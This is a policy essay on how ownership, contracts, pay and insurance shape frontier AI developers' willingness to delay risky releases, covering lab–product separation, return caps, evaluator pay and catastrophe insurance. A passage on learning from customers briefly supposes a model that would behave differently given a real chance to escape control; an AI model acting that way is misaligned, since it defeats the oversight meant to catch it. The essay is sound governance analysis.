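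It is much harder to know whether such percentages apply to catastrophes, because every study relies on events that happen often enough to count. Suppose the sale of the nuclear plants had doubled each reactor's yearly chance of a meltdown, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. Over ten years, the chance of at least one meltdown among 50 reactors would have risen from about 5% to about 10%. Most likely there would have been no meltdown either way, so researchers would have had no direct sign that the danger had doubled. Hausman assumes that minor incidents rise and fall with the risk of disaster, which is reasonable but hard to test.

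Injury figures can hide a growing danger in the same way. In 2014, fires and explosions caused only 0.1% of American workplace injuries that led to lost workdays. If a company reduced its other injuries by 15% but had twice as many explosions, its total injuries would still fall by almost 15%. Cohn and colleagues mention the 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, which killed 15 workers. Investigators found that managers under pressure to cut costs had removed a replacement pressure valve from draft budgets in each of the two previous years. An AI developer could similarly reduce its models' everyday failures while neglecting precautions against something that has never happened.

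An owner's safety record may sometimes look worse on routine measures than in a disaster. Gupta and colleagues cite two studies in which private equity nursing homes did as well as or better than other homes in the COVID-19 pandemic, even though the private equity homes had higher death rates before it. Gupta and colleagues did not study the pandemic, partly because the funds may have chosen homes that the virus would hit less hard.

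## Separating the laboratory from the company that sells products

If selling products and shares makes developers less careful, one remedy is structural separation, in which one organisation trains the models and another sells products based on them. This goes much further than adding a trust or a foundation to a company that still does both. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three settle conflicts between mission and money in favour of money, whatever their legal form. That is too sweeping, since Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and postponed a training run. But if the conclusion is even partly right, it is a reason to want a stronger remedy than a new board.

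### Proposals made on safety grounds

Some reformers want to take frontier training away from companies altogether. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Hausenloy and colleagues, proposes an international laboratory that would be the only institution in the world allowed to do advanced AI research. Governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing anywhere else and make cloud companies block them. *Taking control* (2023) recommends MAGIC as the alternative to a race between corporations. MAGIC could take its time because no rival could legally overtake it. Most of that benefit comes from the ban, however. A profit-making monopoly under the same ban would also lose few customers by waiting, though its owners would still want their profits sooner.

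Two later plans would keep companies involved. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a partnership between companies and a group of allied governments led by the United States, which would concentrate frontier training at a single computing cluster. It argues against leaving the work to companies alone because they have strong incentives to race and lack the legitimacy to make decisions that could affect all of humanity.

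Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out the more detailed plan, though its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong. Nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Germany, would found a project and ban frontier training outside it. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build the models. It would also sell equity. The United States would hold 52%, the other founders 15%, and countries that agreed to stop training frontier models 10%. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries could vote. Private investors would therefore profit from the models but have no say in their release. The voting governments would profit too, so they would have a financial reason to avoid delay.

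Other critics object to private ownership itself. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs should not control it. *Safety Conscious Researchers should leave Anthropic*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that corporate incentives drive Anthropic despite its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and calls for a new nonprofit laboratory. Researchers could start one without a change in the law, but Anthropic would continue without them and have fewer employees pressing for caution.

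In October 2026, Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argued that no frontier developer should go public until Congress has created licensing, independent safety tests and liability rules. It said that the state grants limited liability on the assumption that insurance, regulation or compensation will deal with the harm a company does, but nobody could compensate the victims of an existential catastrophe. Anthropic listed its shares the following month. Postponement would have removed only one source of pressure, because Anthropic would still have had products to sell, private investors and computing bills.

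More modest proposals would separate the people who judge AI models from the companies that build them. *Independent AGI Safety Companies* suggests government-funded firms that would design, test and certify safeguards but never develop AGI. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, recommends that industry money should not fund the writing of safety standards, although developers could fund shared testing equipment. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up their own standards body, according to Inc. Russia's summary of reporting by The Information. Changing who pays for standards would be much easier than breaking up the developers, but developers would still lose as much by delaying their models.

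Developers have shown limited interest in a split. In October 2026, Altman described to OpenAI's staff three ways control of advanced AI might develop. In one, which he called "Demis's plan" after Demis Hassabis, the large laboratories would join a single body, modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN, that would supply AI models to member countries. He did not commit OpenAI to this plan. A month later, OpenAI said that developers must keep competing commercially while they agree on common safety standards.

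### A published design for splitting OpenAI

*Breaking Up OpenAI*, an essay on an investor's blog, describes separating the company's research from its products. It was written before the 2025 restructuring, while investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion. A nonprofit called the AGI Trust would do the research and publish open models for anyone to download and run. A for-profit company would keep the OpenAI name and build products. It could use models from any supplier, and for a limited time it would get early or priority access to the trust's new models.

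The trust would pay for its research with donations, government grants, licence fees and a stake of 10% to 25% in the product company. The stake would have been worth $30 billion to $75 billion at the time. Selling all of it would cover 8 to 20 months of OpenAI's cash burn at the 2026 rate, though some of that spending goes on serving customers. The essay cites a forecast that OpenAI would lose up to $44 billion between 2023 and 2028, which is about as much as its cash burn in 2026 alone.

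The essay argues that the split would restore OpenAI's original mission and make the product company a better investment. The argument does not involve catastrophic risk, and some details of the proposal would work badly if safety were the aim. The nonprofit's stake would make it richer whenever the product company's shares rose. Priority access is most valuable when new models arrive often, so the product company would press for frequent releases. The trust also could not withdraw an open model after publishing it, even if someone found a dangerous use.

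The OpenAI Foundation already owns 26% of OpenAI, slightly more than the essay's upper limit, but it has no laboratory of its own. The proposed trust would employ the researchers and control the models directly, so it would not depend on a company's managers to tell it what a new model could do.

### Separation for the sake of competition

The term structural separation usually comes from competition policy. In AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*, it means breaking up large companies so that they cannot own several stages of a supply chain. Its examples include barring cloud companies from making general-purpose AI models and barring the makers of those models from related markets. The second comes close to separating a laboratory from its products. The institute worries about concentrated economic power, and its report *Artificial Power*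 argues that AI could leave the public worse off even if it works well.

Anthropic has a commercial conflict because it sells its models to companies that write coding software and also sells a coding product that competes with theirs. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) describes how Anthropic cut off one such company, Windsurf, when OpenAI was about to buy it. Customers have few alternatives, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had almost 90% of the business market at the end of 2025. Brookings still opposes banning model makers from selling applications, since they bring skills that customers value. It prefers a rule against unreasonable discrimination between similar customers.

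A separation can achieve one of these aims without the other. If a laboratory with ordinary shareholders made no applications itself and sold access to its models to every software company on equal terms, that would solve the competition problem, but the laboratory would still lose money whenever it delayed a model. A nonprofit laboratory with a fixed income could delay a model without losing income, but if it licensed its models to a single product company, that company might have a monopoly.

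The aims can also conflict. Competition authorities want more companies to enter the market and improve their products quickly, but in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, more teams usually make a disaster more likely. A break-up may weaken large technology companies, as some supporters intend, and still make AI development more dangerous.

### Which work belongs on each side

The boundary between research and products is hard to draw because developers keep training a model after the first and largest stage, teaching it to follow instructions, use software and work for long periods without help. If the product company did this later training, it would need its own researchers and chips, and might become a second frontier laboratory. If the laboratory did all of it, customers' demands would still influence its work through the improvements the product company requested.

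A possible compromise is to let the product company build software around a model without changing the model. The product company could still add risk, because software that lets an agent use more tools or run longer also increases the damage the agent can do. The contract would have to give the laboratory a say in such software.

Separating research from sales would not address the risk of accidents before a model goes on sale. A laboratory without customers would still need to run experimental systems, and it might use its strongest model to speed up its own research. A regulator would have to supervise that work regardless of who owned the laboratory.

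### Who holds the model and who can release it

Control over a model depends on its weights, the numbers that training produces and a computer needs to run it. If the laboratory gives the product company a copy, a contract may let the laboratory demand it back, but the laboratory can't easily check that the company has kept no other copies. If the laboratory keeps the weights and runs the model on its own servers, it can cut off access within minutes. But it then needs enough chips to serve every customer, which makes it a supplier of computing as well as a research laboratory.

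Under Forethought's plan, the project would encrypt the weights, if technically feasible, and divide them between the founding countries. At least two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

Deployment would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States therefore could not release a model alone, and any four of the other founders could block a release. With 52% of the votes, the United States could settle most other questions by itself. For a private split, the simplest rule would let the laboratory's board refuse a release without needing the product company's consent. But this right would offer little protection if the product company could then cut off the laboratory's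 money, and OpenAI's board gave way in 2023 despite its formal power.

### How the payment contract changes the cost of waiting

The contract between the laboratory and the product company could undo much of what the split was meant to achieve. Suppose the product company earns $200 billion a year in revenue from the laboratory's models and pays the laboratory a 20% royalty, which comes to $40 billion a year, or about $3.3 billion a month. If the laboratory holds back a model for a month and the product company loses that month's sales, the laboratory loses that $3.3 billion. With a fixed fee of $40 billion a year, the same delay would cost the laboratory nothing until the contract came up for renewal.

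| Payment to the laboratory | Cost to the laboratory of a month's delay |
|---|---|
| 20% royalty, and the product company loses the whole month's sales | $3.3 billion |
| 20% royalty, but an older model keeps 90% of the sales | $330 million |
| $40 billion on delivery of a new model, with interest at 5% a year | About $170 million |
| Fixed fee of $40 billion a year | Nothing until renewal |
| The same fixed fee, plus a 25% stake in a product company worth $1 trillion that loses 1% of its value | $2.5 billion |

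A laboratory funded by a royalty would lose a twelfth of a year's income, the same share as a combined company. Its loss would be less than the combined company's $16.7 billion in sales for the month, but the laboratory is also much smaller. In the earlier release example, the owners' choice depended on percentages, not company size, so a laboratory with shareholders and a royalty would probably release its models at much the same point as before.

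Paying a laboratory on delivery creates a safety risk as well as an interest cost. A laboratory with large savings could easily wait a month for its $40 billion, but one that needed the money within days to pay for chips might release a model that its own staff thought unsafe.

Under a fixed fee, the product company would pay the same for a late or mediocre model as for an excellent one, so it would ask for delivery dates or a right to cancel, and either would bring the pressure back. It could also punish delays at renewal, when a 5% cut in the fee would cost the laboratory $2 billion a year. Longer contracts would help, as would having several customers whose contracts end in different years.

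A laboratory on a fixed fee might also do less to stop its models from deleting files or leaking data, much as the utilities with regulated prices in Hausman's study had less reason to prevent malfunctions. The contract could reduce the fee for failures that harm customers but not for delayed releases. Both sides would then need a way to tell safety delays from ordinary slowness, which an outside evaluator could judge more credibly than either of them.

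### Shares for the laboratory's staff

Even with a fixed fee, the laboratory's researchers could want an early release if they owned shares in the product company. Suppose 5,000 of them held $50 billion of its stock, or $10 million each on average. If a month's delay lowered the share price by 1%, they would lose an average of $100,000 each. A ban on owning shares would also have to cover options and promises of future jobs, and perhaps keep senior staff from joining the product company for a year or two after leaving the laboratory.

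Such a ban would make hiring harder, since even DeepMind has lost researchers to the prospect of equity elsewhere. A narrower rule might cover only the people who judge whether a model is safe. In the LessWrong discussion *pay risk evaluators in cash not equity*, one contributor concludes that AI companies should ideally pay these evaluators in cash now, without separating the laboratory from the company. The same contributor sees one advantage in equity, which is that an evaluator of complete integrity could later give it up to show that a warning was sincere. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic carried weight partly for that reason. But few evaluators are likely to give up a fortune, and a warning that arrives with a resignation may come too late. Cash pay also doesn't help if managers ignore an evaluator's warning.

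### Safe Superintelligence: investors but no products

Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, left the company in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) that June. SSI's founders planned to build only a safe superintelligence and to sell nothing before it was finished. They said this would keep their work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". By April 2025, SSI had raised about $3 billion from investors, who valued it at $32 billion.

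SSI shows that investors will fund a frontier laboratory without products in exchange for a share of whatever it might eventually earn, at least when they trust its founder. Because it has no customers, it can postpone an experiment without losing sales. If such a laboratory spent $1 billion a year, a month's delay would cost it about $83 million in wages and computing. That is a small fraction of what the royalty laboratory would lose, but each month also brings a laboratory without sales closer to having to raise more money.

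Investors will eventually want evidence of progress, and a laboratory without products has little to show them except more capable models. They may also want to sell. Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2025, and when Ilya Sutskever refused, Meta hired his co-founder and chief executive, Daniel Gross. SSI lost him to a company that sells products even though it had no product company of its own.

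SSI has also raised little money compared with its competitors. At the rate Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, SSI's $3 billion would have lasted about two months. Sutskever argued in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the gap in research was narrower than it looked, because other developers use much of their computing to serve customers. He also said SSI might release something earlier than planned if superintelligence took a long time or if people needed to see powerful AI to understand it. He was free to change the plan because no law or contract with the public required SSI to stay out of the market. According to Silicon Forward's *The Great Frontier AI Reset*, the company had not published a detailed account of its governance by early 2026. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much power its investors would have in a dispute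 over a release.

### What happened when America split its banks

The best-known American precedent for this kind of separation is the Glass-Steagall Act, which Congress passed in 1933 after thousands of banks had failed. The act barred banks that took deposits from underwriting most corporate securities, which means buying a company's new bonds or shares and reselling them to the public. It also stopped banks from sharing directors and officers with securities firms. J.P. Morgan chose to remain a deposit bank, and several of its partners left to start the investment bank Morgan Stanley.

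Supporters of the act believed that combining the two businesses created a conflict of interest. A bank that had lent money to a failing company could help it issue bonds, sell them to trusting customers and use the proceeds to get its own loan repaid. The customers would bear the loss when the company collapsed. Critics of AI developers describe a similar conflict, since the company that knows the most about a model's dangers also makes money by releasing it.

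Kroszner and Rajan tested the banking version of this concern in *Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?* (1994). If commercial banks had been unloading bad loans on the public, the securities they underwrote should have defaulted more often than similar ones underwritten by independent investment banks, which had no such loans to unload. Kroszner and Rajan compared securities issued before the act and found that those underwritten by commercial banks defaulted less often.

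Kroszner and Rajan argue that investors knew about the conflict and were wary of risky securities from a bank. The banks therefore concentrated on safer and better-known companies, whose quality investors could judge for themselves. In a second study, *Organization Structure and Credibility* (1997), they found that investors paid more for securities when a bank underwrote them through a separate affiliate than through an internal department. Banks increasingly chose to use separate affiliates before any law required it.

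This is a warning against assuming that a conflict of interest must cause harm. It doesn't show that separation is unnecessary in AI, because bond buyers could pay less or refuse to buy, and the public can't protect itself from a catastrophe that way. Most customers also can't judge whether a model might help someone build a weapon. The comparison works better for failures that customers can see and avoid.

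Separation also did not make investment banking safe. Lehman Brothers, whose collapse in 2008 worsened a global financial crisis, was mainly an investment bank and could have operated under Glass-Steagall. The act was meant to keep depositors' money away from such firms. An AI laboratory's dangers, however, would reach the public even if it had no commercial ties.

The act's restrictions also weakened over time. From 1987, the Federal Reserve let banks' affiliates earn up to 5% of their revenue from otherwise forbidden kinds of underwriting, and it had raised the limit to 25% by 1997. Congress repealed the ban on affiliation in 1999. If a similar rule for AI allowed the laboratory to offer a few "research previews" to paying customers, its managers would have a strong incentive to ask for more each year.

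### Whether a separated laboratory could afford to compete

OpenAI's experience suggests that donations could not pay for a frontier laboratory. Brookings objects to separating models from applications on related grounds. It argues that if competing models become interchangeable, developers will earn little from selling access to them and will need income from applications to pay for their chips. It cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that AI products must bring in $650 billion a year for investors to earn 10% on $5 trillion of infrastructure.

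But after a split, the product company could still pass part of its income from applications to the laboratory, as in the royalty example, and a long fixed contract might let the laboratory borrow against future payments. Timing is the harder problem, because investors now pay for chips years before the revenue arrives, in the hope of very large profits. Lenders who can earn only interest would take fewer chances on an unproven model. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade and relies on governments to provide much of the money. A government that had invested that much would also care about delays.

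### Learning from customers, and keeping the public informed

Selling products also teaches developers how their models fail. OpenAI says it learned this way from its first product, and a laboratory cut off from customers might learn more slowly about misuse and accidents. The contract could require the product company to report serious failures and share usage records while protecting customers' privacy. That would recover much of the information, though researchers who never speak to customers may not know what to ask for. Even millions of conversations might not show how a model would behave if it had a real chance to escape control.

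Selling products also keeps the public informed, because journalists, academics and rival companies can test a model once it is on sale. A laboratory with nothing to sell could build far stronger systems that outsiders never saw. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have already debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only. A separated laboratory would therefore need a duty to report what its models can do, and outside evaluators with real access to them. These measures would make a separated laboratory safer, but they are not an argument for creating one, because Congress could impose both on today's companies without splitting them.

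### Rivals that don't split

*Breaking Up OpenAI* recommends that the product company be free to use any supplier's models, but this would make it harder for the laboratory to delay a release. If the laboratory held back a model for safety work, the product company could switch to a less careful developer the same week. Customers would hardly notice the delay, and the laboratory would lose income and influence. An exclusive contract would prevent the switch, but the product company might then lose customers to rivals that had never split.

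A law that split only American developers might slow them down and leave Chinese companies free to combine research and sales. Brookings reports that American start-ups already use inexpensive Chinese models, which they can download and run themselves. Altman told OpenAI's staff in October that the company could not currently let itself fall behind its competitors.

Supporters of MAGIC and of an international project would restrict training everywhere they can reach. Under Forethought's plan, countries that stopped training frontier models would receive cheap access to the project's models and a share of its equity, while countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. China seems unlikely to accept this, since it would not be a founder and the United States would hold most of the votes. Forethought concedes that a single project could become bureaucratic and less innovative, and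 that whoever controlled it might abuse a monopoly over the world's most powerful technology.

### Evading the boundary

Companies would look for gaps in any rule. A product company could train a model just below the legal limit and improve it later. A laboratory forbidden to sell software could still earn money by using its models to trade shares or design drugs. Two formally independent firms could share a founder, as Musk's companies do, and that founder could direct both.

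A limit on computing power, like the one proposed with MAGIC, is easier to enforce than a distinction between research and products, because large training runs need data centres that inspectors can find. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power, so regulators would have to lower the limit repeatedly. Each reduction would bring more companies under the rule and give them a reason to lobby against the next one.

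## Proposals that keep private investors but change their incentives

Splitting the developers would take new laws and probably an agreement between countries. Some reformers would instead leave the companies whole and keep their investors, but change what owners, staff or managers gain by taking risks. A company could adopt several of these changes without waiting for Congress.

### Capping what investors can earn

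Developers could cap their investors' returns, as OpenAI once did. In the earlier example, an imaginary company worth $1 trillion would lose $20 billion by delaying a model, but would cut the chance of a ruinous catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. Suppose one investor's shares would be worth $200 billion without a cap, but the investor can receive no more than $100 billion. The delay lowers the uncapped value to $196 billion, so the investor still gets $100 billion. The delay also makes the investor half a percentage point less likely to lose that $100 billion, an expected gain of $0.5 billion.

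An investor whose shares are worth less than the cap reasons like any other shareholder. The table shows how the investor's choice changes with the value of the shares when the cap is $100 billion.

| Value of the shares without a cap | Cost of the delay | Gain from the lower risk | Investor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $1 billion | $0.25 billion | Release |
| $100 billion | $2 billion | $0.5 billion | Release |
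| $101 billion | $1.02 billion | $0.5 billion | Release |
| $102 billion | $0.04 billion | $0.5 billion | Wait |
| $200 billion | Nothing | $0.5 billion | Wait |

Most investors in today's developers would be far below a generous cap. If a company issued no more shares, someone who invested when it was worth $10 billion, with a cap of 100 times the investment, would reach the cap when it was worth $1 trillion. Someone who invested at $300 billion with a cap of ten times would reach it at $3 trillion. Developers raise most of their money late, at high valuations, so a cap would have to be as low as two or three times the investment to affect the people who supply most of the capital, and few of them would risk a total loss for that return.

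A cap also shifts the cost of a delay to whoever receives the excess. Suppose investors have reached caps that entitle them to $600 billion in total, and a nonprofit gets the remaining $400 billion. The nonprofit would bear the whole $20 billion cost of waiting, or 5% of its stake, and would gain only $2 billion from the lower risk. If it considered only its endowment, it would be more eager to release than an ordinary shareholder would be. The cap therefore helps only if the nonprofit cares more about avoiding the catastrophe than about the money.

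In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, the legal scholar Weiss objects that capped owners also gain less from safety work that makes a company more valuable. In Weiss's example, two shareholders own equal parts of a start-up worth $100 million. A new safety feature has an even chance of raising the company's value to $120 million, by preventing lawsuits, or lowering it to $90 million, by costing more than it saves. A shareholder without a cap gains $2.5 million on average and supports the feature. A shareholder with a $50 million cap gains nothing if the feature succeeds and loses $5 million if it fails, so they oppose it. A shareholder with a $5 million cap is indifferent, and one with a $500 million cap behaves as if there were no cap.

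Weiss's example is a good objection to caps set close to what investors expect to earn, but the same shareholder would also oppose a rushed launch with the same odds. A cap near the expected payout discourages gambles of every kind, so whether the public benefits depends on whether reckless launches or useful safety features are more common. A capped owner still has a reason to prevent a catastrophe, because doing so protects money the owner already expects to receive. The example applies mainly to safety work that pays for itself by attracting customers or avoiding lawsuits, and uncapped owners would support that work anyway.

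Investors can also profit in ways that a cap on shares doesn't cover. Deals involving corporate investors supplied 89.7% of the capital that generative AI start-ups raised in 2023. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate venture funds in which only 11% gave financial returns a higher priority than strategic aims, such as early access to technology. A cloud company might gain $0.5 billion on its capped shares if a release were delayed, but it would still oppose the delay if it lost more than that in profits from selling computing. A broader cap could count those profits too, though the developer and the cloud company would then have a reason to disguise them.

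### Overseers who depend on investors

Weiss has a broader doubt about giving power to outsiders such as OpenAI's nonprofit board or Anthropic's trustees. For example, an overseer who cares only about the public might be at a company that has almost run out of cash. The company's investor will provide more only if the company releases a product immediately, without a safety feature. The product would do 5 units of good without the feature and 15 with it. The overseer agrees to the release because closing the company would do 0 units of good, so the public gets 10 fewer units than it would have with the feature.

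If the product would instead do 5 units of harm without the feature and 5 units of good with it, the overseer lets the company close. The public avoids the harm but loses a useful product. Weiss argues that an honest overseer with full legal control can still give way to an investor whom the company can't replace. Overseers may also misjudge a new technology, because the founders nearly always know more about it.

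The investor's threat isn't always believable, because closing the company would also destroy the investor's own stake. If a few months of safety work would make the product a success, the investor does better by waiting. Weiss accepts that overseers have more power when a company depends less on its backers. Anthropic had more than $130 billion in cash in mid-2026 and could have survived a long dispute with any backer. A large cash reserve may therefore protect a safety decision better than a cap does, although companies usually build such reserves by selling more shares.

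### Staff and suppliers with large stakes

OpenAI and Anthropic limited the power of ordinary shareholders and then gave valuable shares to people and companies they couldn't operate without. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, calls this group "superstakeholders". It includes engineers, whose skills are scarce, and technology companies that supply computing power. Both have a shareholder's interest in profit and can also bring the AI developer's work to a halt.

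The chapter contrasts employees who hold shares with workers paid only a salary. If a company gambles and fails, salaried workers may lose their jobs, and if it succeeds they get little of the gain, so they tend to prefer stability. Employees with shares get part of the gain. AI engineers also have less to fear from failure than most employees because rivals would hire them quickly. OpenAI's staff had seen how fast their shares could gain value. The valuation at which they could sell them rose from $29 billion in one sale to $80 billion in the next.

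Start-ups pay employees in shares because they have little cash and banks are reluctant to lend to them. That was a good reason when AI developers were small, but it doesn't explain why one with $100 billion in the bank still pays its safety evaluators in stock. Evaluators paid this way may lose money if they advise against a release.

The simplest remedy is to pay the people who judge risks with cash instead of shares. Suppose a developer has 200 such employees and gives each $600,000 of shares a year. Replacing those shares with cash would cost $120 million a year, less than 0.1% of the cash that Anthropic held. Extending the rule to every technical employee would cost far more.

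Some people argue that evaluators should hold equity because colleagues trust a warning more when it comes from someone who shares their losses. Other staff might see evaluators paid only in cash as a rival camp. Supporters of cash pay reply that a company should act on evidence about the model, and that its process is already broken if the result depends on how loyal the evaluator seems. They are right about how a company ought to work, but a board that must overrule hundreds of engineers may need those engineers' trust. It would therefore help to let respected engineers move into evaluation for a few years and then return.

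Changing future pay would not remove the shares that evaluators already own, so they would have to sell them and invest the money elsewhere. The company would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator. If the term covers everyone who can approve a release, it includes the chief executive, and no cash salary would offset a founder's $20 billion stake.

### Making pay and debt depend on safety

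Another approach is to keep paying staff in shares but make the number of shares depend on safety. The Harvard chapter suggests performance share units, which deliver more or fewer shares after about three years depending on whether the company met its targets. These units could reward staff for avoiding accidents, much as some companies tie executives' pay to carbon emissions.

The timing suits failures that come to light quickly, such as a biased model or a breach of copyright, but works badly for a danger that might appear in ten years, after the shares have been paid out. Staff who would lose shares after an accident would also have a reason not to report it. The chapter recommends an independent referee, similar to Anthropic's trust, because a board that had come to favour profit could choose easy targets.

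The chapter also describes two unusual kinds of debt that could raise cash for salaries. A company doesn't have to repay a "corporate social responsibility bond" if it meets its social goals. "Flexible low yield paper" pays little interest, but turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Suppose the imaginary company owed $20 billion on this paper, and skipping the safety work turned the debt into new shares worth $40 billion. Existing owners would lose the $20 billion difference, which is more than their $15 billion net gain from an early release, so they would wait.

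Lenders who would accept poor returns for the sake of safety are hard to find. OpenAI concluded years ago that people with such motives could not supply enough money. But this debt does not have to fund the whole company. In the example, $20 billion is enough to change a decision worth far more to the public, as long as lenders and owners can agree in advance on what would count as abandoning the mission.

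### Opening ownership to the whole world

In 2025, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a model called open global investment, which treats ordinary shareholding as an advantage. One or more companies would develop very advanced AI, and people and governments everywhere could buy their shares. The host country would regulate the companies and protect foreign shareholders from confiscation. A country that owned part of the leading developer would share in its success, so it would have less reason to start a rival project.

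Bostrom compares his model with a government project like the one that built the atomic bomb. A state project needs only the government's approval, whereas under his model both the company and the host government could refuse to go ahead. Founders and investors would also resist it less than nationalisation, which matters if there is little time to set anything up.

Wide ownership could also bring shareholders' interests closer to the public's. Suppose 5 billion adults each owned $200 of the imaginary company, and the $50 trillion catastrophe would cost each of them $10,000. A delay would lower the value of each person's shares by $4 but bring them a benefit worth $51, so everyone would want to wait. But someone with more than about $3,300 of shares would still prefer the early release. Shareholders normally vote in proportion to their shares, so a few large holders could outvote billions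 of small ones.

The recent listings of SpaceX and Anthropic left most of the votes with their founders. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, whose theory the Harvard chapter builds on, also doubt that scattered shareholders would protect the public. They argue that people act on their conscience when they feel responsible for the outcome, and a small shareholder's vote almost never decides it. Shareholders who dislike pollution may therefore sell to a bidder who plans to pollute more. Directors who fear losing their jobs in such a takeover will cut standards first.

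Critics also object that the model keeps the race going. Several companies could still compete to be first, and a worldwide market for their shares would help them raise money. Governments could avoid funding the companies directly by buying shares only from existing investors, but the extra demand would still raise the share price and make the next fundraising cheaper.

Bostrom answers that governments could regulate the companies as strictly as they liked and sign whatever international agreements they could reach. That is a fair defence of the ownership model's compatibility with safety, but the safety would then come from the regulation. A worldwide group of owners might make a treaty easier to reach, because a country with shares in the leading company would lose less by giving up its own project. This is a reason to expect less rivalry between states, but it gives a single company little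 reason to delay an AI model.

Others find the model unfair because it would let founders and early investors keep enormous fortunes even though, in the critics' view, they helped create the danger. Bostrom replies that people invested under the existing rules and that governments should be slow to punish them afterwards. Governments could still tax the largest gains more heavily.

### Compulsory insurance

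Gabriel Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, proposes requiring AI developers to insure against harm they might do to others, as most American states require of drivers. Insurers would have a reason to assess a developer's risks accurately, because they would lose money on claims if they underestimated the risks and lose the customer if they exaggerated them.

An insurer could also refuse to renew a policy until the developer fixed a weakness in its security, and could reassess the risk whenever the developer began a much larger training run or published a model's weights. Weil points out that in 1894 fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories because they needed honest tests of electrical equipment. The government would set the amount of cover and check that insurers could pay, without having to judge the models itself.

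Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes a version modeled on nuclear power liability rules in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. Developers alone would be liable for critical incidents, even if they had not been careless. Their liability would be limited to a fixed amount, and they would have to insure it.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout sets out the requirement in more detail. It would apply to a few frontier developers, cover only named catastrophic risks and start at about $2 billion. Developers could not insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, because a subsidiary would do little to restrain its parent. Trout would prefer developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. A mutual could pay for safety research that benefits all its members, and borrow engineers from one member to assess another. If the developers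 failed to set one up, the government could make commercial insurers provide the cover jointly.

Insurers are currently pulling back from AI risk. State regulators have approved more than 80% of their requests to exclude AI damage from business policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. New AI-specific policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of coverage, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement out of its own funds.

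### Whether insurers would reward safety

Cybersecurity insurance is a discouraging precedent for AI insurance. In 2012, American officials hoped that insurers would work out which precautions prevented attacks and charge careful companies less. Most insurers instead based prices on a customer's revenue and industry, according to *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). They relied on questionnaires, which might establish that a company encrypted its data but not whether it had done so properly. Attackers also changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future risks.

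Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do the same, because AI changes quickly and a proper inspection is expensive. A developer would then pay the same premium however careful it was. They conclude that governments should require tests and reports instead of waiting for insurers to do it.

Trout replies that even a crude price can discourage a company from doing too much dangerous work. Insurers can also require basic precautions without measuring exactly how much each one helps, as they did when they required customers to log in with more than a password. The planned mutual would have more reason to study the risks than an ordinary insurer, since it would cover only a handful of developers and have no competitors to copy its research. This reply is plausible, but it depends on lawmakers creating such a mutual. If they only required developers to buy a policy, the result would probably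 be the same as in computer security.

### Why cover runs out

A harder problem is that a catastrophe could cost far more than insurance would cover. Trout expects commercial insurers to become unwilling to cover a developer for much more than $500 million, and estimates that the most any company can buy is about $20 billion. Suppose the imaginary company had $20 billion of cover from an insurer that knew the risks exactly. An early release would raise the insurer's average payout by 0.5% of $20 billion, or $100 million, and the premium would rise by about as much. The owners would pay it, because they would still be almost $15 billion better off releasing the model.

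The insurer would have little reason to insist on a delay either. It would save $100 million on average by refusing cover until the company finished the safety work, but the company could pay it more than that to provide cover sooner. The premium alone could change the owners' decision only if the cover exceeded $3 trillion. All American property and liability insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of capital, which also has to support every other risk they insure.

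Weil accepts that premiums will not reflect the most extreme risks, but he argues that the same precautions, such as stronger containment while a company tests a model, often reduce both small and large dangers. The break-in at Hugging Face supports this, since weak containment allowed it and could also allow something much worse. Insurance should therefore reduce catastrophic risk somewhat, but nobody knows by how much, and some precautions prevent only disasters that no insurer covers.

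Investors could supply a little more cover through catastrophe bonds, which already pay for losses from hurricanes and earthquakes. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) describes how developers would use them. Investors would put money into a separate fund, and the developer would pay them perhaps 10% to 14% of that amount each year. If a defined disaster occurred, the fund would go to the victims and the investors would lose their money. Safer developers would pay a lower rate.

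Reti and Weil estimate that five developers paying $10 million a year each could support a fund of $350 million to $500 million. The larger figure would cover a hundred-thousandth of a $50 trillion catastrophe. A safety discount on a $10 million payment would also be far too small to influence a release worth billions. The bonds might still be useful as a signal, since investors who demanded a much higher rate would reveal that they thought the danger was greater than developers admitted.

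### Sharing the bill and punishing near misses

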